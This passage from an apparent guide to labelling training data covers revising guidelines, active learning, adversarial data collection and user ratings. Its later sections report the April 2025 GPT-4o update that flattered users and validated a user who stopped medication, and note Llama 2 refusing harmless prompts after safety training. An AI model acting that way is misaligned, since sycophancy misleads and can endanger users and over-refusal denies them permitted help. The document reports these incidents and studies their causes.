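Volkov and colleagues conclude that nobody can realistically label a dataset like ImageNet in one pass. One project isn't enough to prove this for every task, and ImageNet's inherited classes were unusually messy. But this team had seven trained people, years of research into the dataset's faults and direct contact between labellers and researchers. A commercial project with less preparation should probably budget for a second pass from the start.

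### What to do with finished labels

After a change, a developer has four main choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything | The change could affect most items, or the dataset is small | The developer pays again for labels that were still correct |
| Relabel the affected items | The change is narrow and the items are easy to find | Any search will miss some of them |
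| Keep the versions apart | The old labels still answer a useful question | There is less data for each version |
| Discard the affected labels | The data is cheap to replace or will soon be out of date | The model may see too few examples of the cases that changed |

The team that wants its filter to catch threats to property has 50,000 labels, and 4,000 of the comments contain such threats. Relabelling everything at the original price of $0.60 per label would cost $30,000.

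The team could instead build a filter to find the comments that need new labels. Suppose the filter finds 90% of the 4,000 affected comments, and half of the comments it flags are affected. It would then flag 7,200 comments, of which 3,600 are affected. Relabelling all 7,200 at $0.60 each would cost $4,320, about a seventh of the cost of relabelling everything. The other 400 affected comments, 0.8% of the dataset, would keep their old labels.

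To be sure of correcting those 400, the team would have to relabel the other 42,800 comments for $25,680. That is about $64 for each outdated label, compared with $1.20 for each one that the filter found. For most training data, the money would be better spent on new comments.

The simplest filter is a keyword search. Words such as "burn", "torch" and "smash" would find many threats to property, but not "That car won't be there in the morning". Elvira Astoreca (2024), in *Changing Guidelines*, also suggests searching for texts similar to known examples and filtering by earlier answers. If labellers recorded which rule they applied to each item, as some teams have them do in pilots, the developer can find every item that relied on the rule in question.

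The team should check the assumed 90% figure. It could inspect 500 random comments that the filter didn't flag. If the filter works as expected, about five of them will contain threats to property. But five in 500 is also consistent with anything from about 140 to 1,000 missed comments in total, so the filter might find anywhere between 78% and 96% of the affected ones. A sample of this size can therefore rule out a very low detection rate, but it can't measure the rate precisely.

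A filter for finding affected items is less useful when a change affects many of them. If half the comments were affected, picking comments at random would work as well as a filter whose flags are right half the time. The ReImageNet team's decision to stop labelling tiny objects could affect almost any image, so it made sense to go through all the images again.

The test set should follow the new standard, whether or not the training data does. Suppose a separate test set of 2,000 comments includes 160 with threats to property, all labelled "fine" under the old rule. A model that applies the new rule perfectly would score 92%, while one that applies the old rule perfectly would score 100%. The developer could choose the wrong model if it doesn't spend the $1,200 needed to relabel the test set.

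Elvira Astoreca likewise recommends updating the test set first if a team can't review everything. For the training data, Astoreca suggests accepting some noise and giving recent labels more weight. This weighting is easy to apply, but it also reduces the influence of the 46,000 old labels that are still correct. If a filter can identify the doubtful labels, it would be better to down-weight only those.

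Some teams avoid the problem by labelling the test set last. In *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled medical terms in 317 research abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare brain disorders. They first worked separately through 247 training abstracts while refining the guidelines. After that, they both labelled the 70 test abstracts, measured their agreement and settled their differences. They then applied the resulting decisions to the training abstracts. This works well for a few hundred documents, but a company that needs to test a model every week can't wait until the guidelines are finished.

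Comparisons and demonstrations can be harder to repair than category labels. If OpenAI decides that an answer shouldn't reinforce a delusion, and both answers in an old pair do, someone has to supply a better answer, because choosing the other one doesn't help. If the answers come from a model that the developer no longer trains, it makes sense to discard the pair and collect judgements on the current model's answers. Where a model grades answers against written rules, the developer can update the rule without collecting new labels.

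Keeping versions apart makes sense when data labelled under the old rule is still useful. The team's original labels remain a good record of threats to people, which another product might need.

### Recording which rules the labellers used

A developer can relabel selectively only if it knows which rules produced each label. Saeeda and colleagues report that companies in the driving industry typically keep their guidelines under version control, saving each edition and recording what changed. But some interviewees said that labellers adapted to changes without updated documents or training.

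The head of research at one supplier said that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of its labels for 3D scans, and complained that the team couldn't trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. The same person wanted records "so we know which batch followed which version of the rules". Saeeda and colleagues recommend logging every change, linking each batch to a version of the guidelines and telling labellers promptly.

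For the threat filter, the log might look like this:

| Version | Released | Change | Old labels to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 March | First version used in production | None |
| 1.1 | 9 March | Adds two examples of people reporting threats they received | A sample of reported threats, in case labellers had misread the rule |
| 2.0 | 30 March | Threats to property now count as "violating" | Comments marked "fine" that mention damage to property |

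A new whole number in the version marks a change that should alter labels, and a new decimal marks a clarification. A manager can then see that labels from versions 1.0 and 1.1 are probably safe to combine, while combining 1.1 and 2.0 would mix two standards.

The date of a label doesn't reliably show which version of the instructions the labeller used. A labeller who saved a copy on 2 March may still be using it in April, and a vendor may pass on a change several days late. The labelling tool should therefore display the current instructions and automatically store their version number with each label. If the tool can't do this, Elvira Astoreca suggests always releasing changes on the same day of the week. If everyone switches on time, the team then knows which day's labels are the first to follow the new rule.

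When the instructions change, hidden test items need new reference labels at the same time. Otherwise, careful labellers will lose marks for following the latest version, as happened in Chang and colleagues' blind test. The labelling tool may also need a new button or category. One interviewee in the driving study called it a bottleneck when the requirements changed but the tool didn't support them.

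A new rule can also change how long each item takes. At the centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited, teams timed themselves on each new type of task and proposed an hourly target to the client. One team's test suggested 50 tasks an hour, but the client pushed for 60 to 70. A developer that adds a difficult question and keeps the old target may well get careless answers.

### Frequent small revisions or rare large ones

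Releasing each change as soon as it is ready limits the number of labels that follow a faulty rule. It also makes the affected items easier to find, because the team has to look for only one kind of item. But every release takes up labellers' time, and people who have to learn a new rule every few days may mix up the versions. Saving changes for a large release avoids some of this disruption, but it means the team knowingly collects bad labels in the meantime.

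A rough calculation can help. Suppose 100 labellers produce 10,000 labels a week. Each week the team discovers one new gap, which affects 1% of comments, so every week of delay adds 100 outdated labels. At the filter's rates above, dealing with them costs $1.08 per affected label, or $108. Each release takes every labeller 20 minutes to read, which at $18 an hour costs $600. If the team releases changes every T weeks, each gap waits T/2 weeks on average, so

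average weekly cost = $600 / T + $108 × T / 2

| Weeks between releases | Reading time per week | Relabelling per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $54 | $654 |
| 3 | $200 | $162 | $362 |
| 4 | $150 | $216 | $366 |
| 13 | $46 | $702 | $748 |

In this example, releasing changes every three or four weeks costs about half as much as releasing them weekly or quarterly. The best interval depends on the project. A team of five can meet every day at very little cost, while a project with thousands of labellers at several vendors has good reason to release changes less often. The estimate also depends on a large release taking no longer to learn than a small one. If reading time grows with the number of changes, grouping them saves less.

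Urgent changes shouldn't wait for the next release. If labellers are rewarding answers that could hurt someone, a developer can pause the affected tasks the same day and let the rest continue. Pausing also avoids paying for labels the team knows it will have to replace.

Frequent revisions can also leave a team with too many rules, because people tend to add rules more readily than they remove them. *ValiAssist* (2026), which concerns criteria for checking AI-written feedback to programming students, warns that criteria can pile up until they overlap or contradict each other. An occasional larger revision gives the team a chance to merge and delete rules. Google did some of this in November 2023, when it simplified the definitions on one of its rating scales and shortened the guidelines (Tucker, 2023).

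A rewrite meant only to simplify the instructions can still change how people label. Before releasing it, the team could ask a few labellers to relabel 200 finished items using the new text, then check every label that changes. Some changes will be ordinary inconsistency, so a second group should relabel the same items using the old text for comparison. At $0.60 a label, three people in each group would cost $720, much less than it would cost to discover the difference after another 50,000 labels.

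## Choosing which model errors to send back for labelling

A filter that reads a million comments a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Finding those mistakes requires correct labels, and a developer can afford to label only a tiny share of the comments. After each round of training, the developer therefore has to guess which comments are worth labelling next. One way is active learning, which uses the current model's scores to choose what to label.

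### Six ways to select items

| Selection rule | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Errors in proportion to how often they occur | Rare errors |
| High scores, where the model thinks a violation is likely | Rare violations, and false alarms | Violations that the model scores low |
| Uncertain scores, close to 50% | Items near the boundary between two labels | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
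| Failed tests | Known weaknesses, and old faults that have come back | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Attacks by testers | Weaknesses that ordinary use rarely exposes | How common each weakness is |
| Disagreement between models | Items that at least one model gets wrong | Mistakes that all the models share |

A filter might give "I'd kill for a coffee" a 97% chance of being a threat. A search through the high scores would find this false alarm. An uncertainty rule would pick "You're dead, mate", which scores 52%. Neither method would find the veiled threat "That car won't be there in the morning", which scores only 3%, but a tester might think of it, or a second model might score it differently.

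A random sample could also include it, but only if the sample is large enough. If an error affects a share f of comments, the chance that n random comments include at least one example is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 2,000 random labels, a team has an 86% chance of seeing an error that affects one comment in 1,000, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 10,000.

Testers can find faults that have little to do with the meaning of a text. When OpenAI staff attacked their own moderation model before releases, they found that it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

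Uncertain scores are harder to interpret. The model may have seen too few comments like "You're dead, mate", in which case more labels should help. Or the comment may be ambiguous to everybody, so the developer would be paying for nearly random labels. If two or three people each labelled a sample of the uncertain items, the results would show which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's three sampling streams

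For the moderation system it built in 2022, OpenAI used three of these rules side by side. In each cycle the latest model scored a large random batch of user prompts, and the team chose prompts for labelling in three parallel streams:

1. A random sample, which kept part of the training data similar to real traffic.
2. A random selection from the prompts that scored above a threshold in some category.
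3. The prompts whose scores were closest to 0.5.

The team then pooled the streams and weighted each group of prompts of similar origin by the square root of its size, so that large groups didn't fill the whole batch. A group with 100 times as many prompts as another got only ten times the weight.

Markov and colleagues tested this method by training one model with it and another with random sampling. Both began with the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 prompts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the prompts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

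Self-harm made up 0.04% of OpenAI's earlier sample, so 10,000 random labels would include about four cases. In the team's active learning experiment, self-harm made up 0.09% of the random sample and 1.85% of the selected one, or about 9 and 185 cases per 10,000 labels. The team reports that active learning found up to 22 times as many undesired items as random sampling, with the largest gain for hateful threats.

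These multiples are rough. If the percentages cover all three rounds, each method produced about 6,000 labels, and the random sample contained only about five cases of self-harm and two hateful threats. One more threat in that sample would have changed the multiple of 22 considerably. But in all eight categories, active learning found at least ten times as many examples, and the model trained on them improved more.

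### When random selection is good enough

Violations were rare in OpenAI's traffic, so when prompts were sampled at random, most labels went to harmless ones. With preference comparisons, by contrast, a model can learn something from almost any pair of answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still argues for selecting pairs, on the usual grounds that human labels are expensive, especially in specialist fields, so a developer should buy only the most informative ones.

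*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one selection method on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges in place of human labellers. The method first picked the prompts where the model's answers were least predictable (highest entropy), then the pairs of answers with the largest gap between the scores the model implicitly gave them. Compared with choosing pairs at random, the method did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

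Selecting pairs did prevent some breakdowns. When Gemma-2B, a small model, was trained on random pairs to become less harmful, its average accuracy on standard tests fell by about 10 or 12 points with two of the judges, though only some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed.

The long computing time might be acceptable if it saved many expensive human labels, but in this study it didn't. Other methods could do better. *CoAct* (2026) describes an opposite rule, which selects pairs with nearly equal reward scores because those scores don't clearly predict which answer people would prefer. With a gap of 0.1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 52%, so either choice by a labeller would give the model new information.

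But people are also least reliable on close pairs. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early chatbot, the helpfulness reward model predicted labellers' choices 80.7% of the time when they called an answer "significantly better", but 54.7% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. According to the report, accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. For now, it seems sensible to use active learning to look for rare items and to choose ordinary comparisons mostly at random.

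### Ranking the errors

After finding a set of errors, the developer has to decide which are worth a batch of labels. A simple score combines three estimates:

priority = errors per 10,000 items × harm of one error × chance that new labels fix it

For the threat filter, it might look like this:

| Error | Per 10,000 comments | Harm (1 to 10) | Chance that labels fix it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
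| Flags people who quote abuse they received | 30 | 2 | 80% | 48 |
| Misses threats with disguised spelling, such as "k1ll" | 5 | 10 | 70% | 35 |
| Flags jokes between friends because it can't see the thread | 60 | 2 | 10% | 12 |
| Treats threats against companies inconsistently because the standard doesn't mention them | 20 | 3 | 0% | 0 |

The most common error ranks third because labels can't fix it, though an engineer could by giving the filter the whole conversation. The last error needs a decision about the rule, after which new labels may be well worth buying. The harm scores are judgements, and a team might reasonably rank any error that could kill someone first, whatever its calculated score. The frequencies should come from a random sample, since testers' reports cover only what testers looked for.

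To estimate how likely labels are to help, the team can ask three people to label a few dozen examples of the error without seeing the model's answers. If they disagree, the labelling standard probably needs another rule. If they agree, the team should look for similar items in the training data. If there are very few, new labels should help, and if many have the wrong label, those need relabelling. If the data already contains plenty of correct examples, the fault probably lies in the training method or in the information the model receives.

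*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes several such faults in a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The reward model favoured English answers, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct it, as well as training examples based on the failures. The error rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

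Labels mattered much less for another fault, in which the chatbot repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The team mainly changed the training, for example by penalising long answers, and these loops became 57.8% less common.

Overuse of emojis also had a cause that new comparisons might not have fixed. The researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could no longer reward them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team began cleaning up the training prompts.

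The *Llama 2* team fixed one fault using data it already had. The model's third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, apparently because it had trained only on answers sampled from the previous version. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

### Why comparisons go stale

With preference data, the errors also change each time the model does. Suppose an early chatbot gives curt answers, and labellers usually prefer the longer of two. After training on these comparisons, the chatbot writes long answers to everything, and its main fault is padding. The old comparisons still favour length, and few of them would teach a reward model to tell a full answer from a padded one.

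This is why developers want on-policy data, which is collected on the current model's answers. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the need for it is not well documented publicly, although reports on several well-known models describe repeated rounds of collection. Demonstrations don't become outdated in the same way, because they don't depend on the current model's answers.

Nie and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They trained reward models on all the comparisons available at four points in late 2024, then tested each on every batch. The table shows how often each model picked the answer labellers had preferred; guessing would give 50%.

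| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month, then stayed roughly steady. Some of the drop may come from new prompts rather than new answers. On a separate set of comparisons, which labellers made while chatting with the model, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%.

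Old comparisons were still useful when combined with new ones. The December model did as well on September's comparisons as the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit this to almost unchanged labelling guidelines, which kept the batches from contradicting each other.

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version of the model before each round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for the next generation, with harder prompts as the models improved. The team used every comparison to train the reward model. But for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a reward model, it used only the latest batches. This is a good compromise for a developer who wants to keep using old labels.

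### SAM 3's cycle of errors and labels

*SAM 3* (2025) documents a full cycle from errors to new data. SAM 3 is a Meta model that outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". For most of the project, the work went as follows:

1. An AI model suggested phrases for an image, and the current SAM 3 outlined the matching objects.
2. A checker accepted or rejected the outlines.
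3. A checker then looked for matching objects that had no outline.
4. If any were missing, people corrected the image by adding, removing or editing outlines.
5. The team retrained SAM 3 on the results and used the new version for the next images.

The separate check for missing objects is valuable because, as Penquitt and colleagues found, these are easy to overlook when reviewing existing outlines.

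The team began with random images and human checkers, and collected 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases before it started looking for failures. In the second phase, AI checkers took over many routine decisions, which left people free for the hardest cases. The team also began adding phrases for things that weren't in the image but that SAM 3 was likely to wrongly detect. It retrained the model six times during this phase and seven times in the next, when it looked for harder images from more fields. For video, which takes longer to label, people concentrated on crowded clips and clips where the model had lost track of an object.

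On a benchmark where three people had labelled each item, SAM 3 scored 54.1, more than double the best earlier system's score and about 74% of the estimated human score. The team had also changed the model's design and greatly increased the amount of data, so the score doesn't show how much the search for failures contributed.

### Training on errors collected on purpose

Two experiments from 2021 tested that more directly. For the first, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had online workers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They assigned the workers to groups at random. Some saw a model's answer to each question and earned a 15-cent bonus whenever it was wrong. Others wrote questions without a model.

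The researchers then made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Training questions | Test questions that had fooled a model | Ordinary test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only questions that fooled the model | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Random questions from people trying to fool it | 48.0% | 72.5% |
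| Ordinary questions | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training on failures helped with similar failures but hurt performance on ordinary questions. Another model, BERT, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on failures.

Training on a mix of failures and ordinary data can still lower accuracy. After training on 23,100 existing questions, RoBERTa answered 61.9% correctly on SQuAD, a widely used reading test. Adding questions that had fooled the model reduced this to 58.2%, while adding the same number of new ordinary questions raised it to 66.6%.

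The likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked about. In one pair of held-out sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled the model. The model was probably good at dates, so people asked about them less, and the new data gave it less practice with them. A random sample of the same workers' questions usually worked better than only the successful attacks. A developer who pays testers to attack a model should therefore also keep the failed attempts.

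The second experiment ran for much longer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had workers write sentences that either did or didn't follow from a paragraph. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, and another wrote without a model. The sentences written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds. But after 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences meant to fool it made 26% fewer errors, on a test that experts had written without a model, than the one trained on the other group's sentences.

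Each attack example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but by then adding more ordinary data barely helped. However, all the sentences concerned the same ten paragraphs, and the gain did not carry over to two outside datasets, where the models performed about equally well.

These were small models with simple tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to a modern chatbot. Still, the results support the SAM 3 team's approach of using ordinary data first and failures later. They also suggest retraining the model often, so that testers don't keep attacking weaknesses it no longer has.

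### Over-correction

Fixing one error can lead a model to make the opposite one. Markov and colleagues found that their filter could learn to treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hate. It also gave high scores to harmless text that mentioned a colour, such as "I hate black cats!"

In *Llama 2*, the team kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores improved and the average helpfulness score held steady, but the chatbot refused more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of requests in ordinary use, but a much larger share of 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". The average score didn't reveal this problem, so a team needs a separate test for refusals of harmless requests.

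Selection can cause over-correction by making an error look more common than it is. Suppose half the comments in the threat filter's training set are threats, but only 1% of real comments are. If the threats and harmless comments are otherwise typical, the team can correct the filter's scores as follows:

real odds = filter's odds × (odds of a threat in real traffic / odds of a threat in training)

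A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a threat are 1 to 99 in real traffic and 1 to 1 in training, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Without the correction, roughly 11 out of 12 comments with that score would be false alarms. Items chosen because their scores were uncertain aren't typical, so a team that uses them should set its cut-off by checking a random sample.

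A selection rule can also accidentally favour particular subjects. Nie and colleagues first looked for difficult training prompts by choosing those whose answers had low average reward scores. Long conversations scored lower whatever their quality, so role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. The team then switched to prompts whose answers varied widely in score. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 1, the prompt may belong to a low-scoring type, but scores of 0, 2, 5 and 7 suggest that the model can answer well but often doesn't.

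Another remedy is to pair each correction with similar items that need the opposite label. OpenAI's team created 69,000 artificial examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. The model's score for detecting hate, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but its score for very graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The artificial examples did not remove the need for real ones. After the team added 60,000 labelled prompts from real traffic, the two scores rose to 0.843 and 0.443.

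### Random samples and separate tests

A random stream shows whether the model is improving on what people actually send it. Selected items can't show this unless the team corrects for how it chose them. Say a filter scores 500,000 comments, of which 10,000 score above 50%. The team labels 500 from the high-scoring group and finds 100 errors, then labels 500 from the rest and finds five. Pooling the labels gives an error rate of 10.5%. Weighting each group by its real size gives

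0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.38%

The low-scoring group also contains more errors, about 4,900 compared with 2,000, even though each one is harder to find. OpenAI's team changed its mix of streams over time. No figure is established for the random share, but a team that cut it to zero would be unable to make this calculation.

A team should also set the test set aside before selecting any training data, and check that near-copies of its items don't end up in training. The *Llama 2* team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, which is a good test of whether a reward model has learned that batch. Meta's later figures suggest that this test wouldn't show how well the reward model will judge the next version's answers.

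A test made only of a model's past failures is particularly misleading. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, a version of BERT trained on half as much of the original data was clearly worse than the original BERT on ordinary questions, with 66.1% correct compared with 73.3%. Yet it scored higher on the questions that had fooled the original, with 8.4% compared with 0%. The original scored 0% because the test included only questions it had got wrong. Past failures are useful for checking that a fix worked, but a team should also compare models on a random test set.

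A random test set may contain too few examples of an error as rare as self-harm content was in OpenAI's traffic. The team can add a second set of selected cases, as long as it reports the two scores separately.

It also helps to have two measures that come from different data. The 12th version of Meta's chatbot won 70.7% of reward-model comparisons based on user traffic, but only 43.7% of those based on internal conversations. After release, Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap like this as a warning, and aim to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

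Test items should have more labels than training items. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on comparisons with one randomly chosen label each, training seemed to make no difference, as accuracy was 59.0% before and after. On items where three labellers all agreed, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Dropping the disputed items makes a test easier and less typical of real use, so it makes sense to keep them in a separate group.

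## Using the ratings and chats of ordinary users

Developers can also learn from unpaid users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to Cox, and they can rate an answer with a click or complain about it in the chat. Their reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from real use of the product. But users haven't read any labelling instructions and can reward whatever they like.

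### What a product collects

| What the user does | What the developer learns | Possible training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs up or thumbs down | Whether this user liked one answer | A label for a single answer |
| Chooses between two answers | Which one this user preferred | A preference comparison |
| Rewords the request and tries again | The first answer probably missed the point | A rough comparison, if the user accepts the second answer |
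| Complains or corrects the answer | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | A revised answer for the model to imitate |

A user's choice between two answers can train a reward model in the usual way. Lambert reports that the image-generation company Midjourney shows users several images for each request and trains on their selections. Other products may use such choices only to compare models. Some choices also provide very little information, as in Lambert's own example from ChatGPT, where the two answers had almost the same content.

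A thumbs up or down concerns only one answer, so it doesn't supply the pair that an ordinary reward model needs. Lambert mentions a method that can use single ratings, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). It starts from how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

r = log(probability of the answer now / its probability before this training)

In its simplest form, KTO then reduces one of two quantities:

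loss for a liked answer = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

loss for a disliked answer = 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Here σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, z is the average of r over the model's own answers, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training raises the probability of liked answers and lowers that of disliked ones, but each answer has less effect once its probability has changed a lot. A developer can instead train a separate model to predict users' ratings and use its predictions as a reward.

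Complaints hold more information, but someone has to find them and decide which ones matter. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to pick out feedback in real chats. A second model judged that only 47.9% of the negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person who reviewed 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them.

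In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The complaint is sincere, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. A developer can have paid reviewers judge the chat first, which costs more but should catch feedback like this.

### Who rates answers, and what they reward

Most users probably rate very few answers, and those who give ratings may not be typical. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and users like 9,000 of them. If people rate 1% of the answers they like and 5% of those they dislike, the developer receives 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. About 36% of the ratings are negative, although users dislike only 10% of the answers.

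This needn't matter if the developer only compares versions of the chatbot and people's rating habits stay the same. But suppose a new version flatters its users, and they now rate 2% of the answers they like. The developer receives 180 thumbs up, and the negative share of ratings falls to 22%. The new version looks much better, even though users like as many answers as before.

Some groups may also rate more often than others. If programmers make up a tenth of users but rate four times as often as everyone else, they supply nearly a third of the ratings. Asking for ratings on randomly chosen answers would help, though people can ignore the request.

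Another problem is sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites research in which well-written sycophantic answers were preferred to correct ones a "non-negligible fraction of the time". Paid labellers have this weakness too, but users are judging replies to their own ideas. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. In a consumer product, the same person always does both. Users know what they meant by a prompt, whereas the InstructGPT labellers had to guess.

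Users also tend to rate an answer before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may be delighted with an encouraging reply and regret following it six months later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found out how much these biases can matter when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

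A journalist at Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on ideas for an outline and got praise such as "absolutely pivotal". In a more worrying case described by Georgetown Law, a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several that OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

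Adding a signal from user ratings can change which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 7 and the flattering one 5, while the signal from user ratings scores them 4 and 8. If ratings have 10% of the weight in the combined score, the honest answer wins by 6.7 to 5.3. If they have 40%, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 5.8. The order flips once ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

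OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model generally did well on automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

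The user trial was a poor check for flattery. Such trials at OpenAI measured thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, and the flattering answers that the new reward encouraged were likely to score well on these measures. A developer who trains on user ratings needs at least one test that doesn't depend on them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

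- test for sycophancy before releases
- treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This aim is sensible, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure and depends on many things besides one answer. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would probably take substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

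### Project Lily

OpenAI also pays people to judge answers to users' real prompts. On 14 September 2026, Cox revealed that hundreds of contractors were doing this under the name Project Lily. These contractors, described in the first section, read a prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarise the request, and then rate and critique several answers. The requests therefore come from users, but the answers are judged by contractors following written rules.

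According to one guide, an excellent answer is accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) lists faults that reviewers look for, including sycophancy, condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but it must not claim human experience with phrases such as "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

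These rules can be hard to apply together. If a user has just lost a parent, "I know what that's like" breaks the rule about human experience, while a purely factual reply may be too cold. One reviewer complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. Reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, so a well-written answer with a subtle error could get a high rating. OpenAI would need to check accuracy separately, and Tech Times infers that other teams do so.

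Reviewers don't see usernames, but a summary of the user's "memories" sometimes appears above the prompt. It can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. The summary may help a reviewer work out what the user wants, but it also makes the person easier to identify. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret.

OpenAI told Cox that a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, processes the chats first. The company admits that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. A filter might leave in "the only vet on the island", which identifies someone without naming them. OpenAI's filter can also remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. If it removes too much, reviewers may not understand the request. Contractors must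 escalate any personal information they notice, but they can only do so after reading it.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. It does so for users who switch on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

### What users have agreed to

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on conversations from personal accounts unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. According to its help pages, staff and outside service providers may also read chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI doesn't train by default on customers' data from its business products or the API, which lets other companies' software use its models, but organisations can choose to share data, including feedback.

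Anthropic may train on personal chats with Claude, its chatbot, if the user's privacy setting allows it. Whatever the setting, it may also use chats that it has flagged for safety review or that users have rated. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic can store the entire conversation for up to five years, though it separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats under the general setting. If a customer of its commercial products rates a chat, Anthropic can train on that chat too.

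Under its August 2025 terms, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. It doesn't train on deleted chats. For Google's Gemini, Constantin mentions only a notice that humans review some saved chats.

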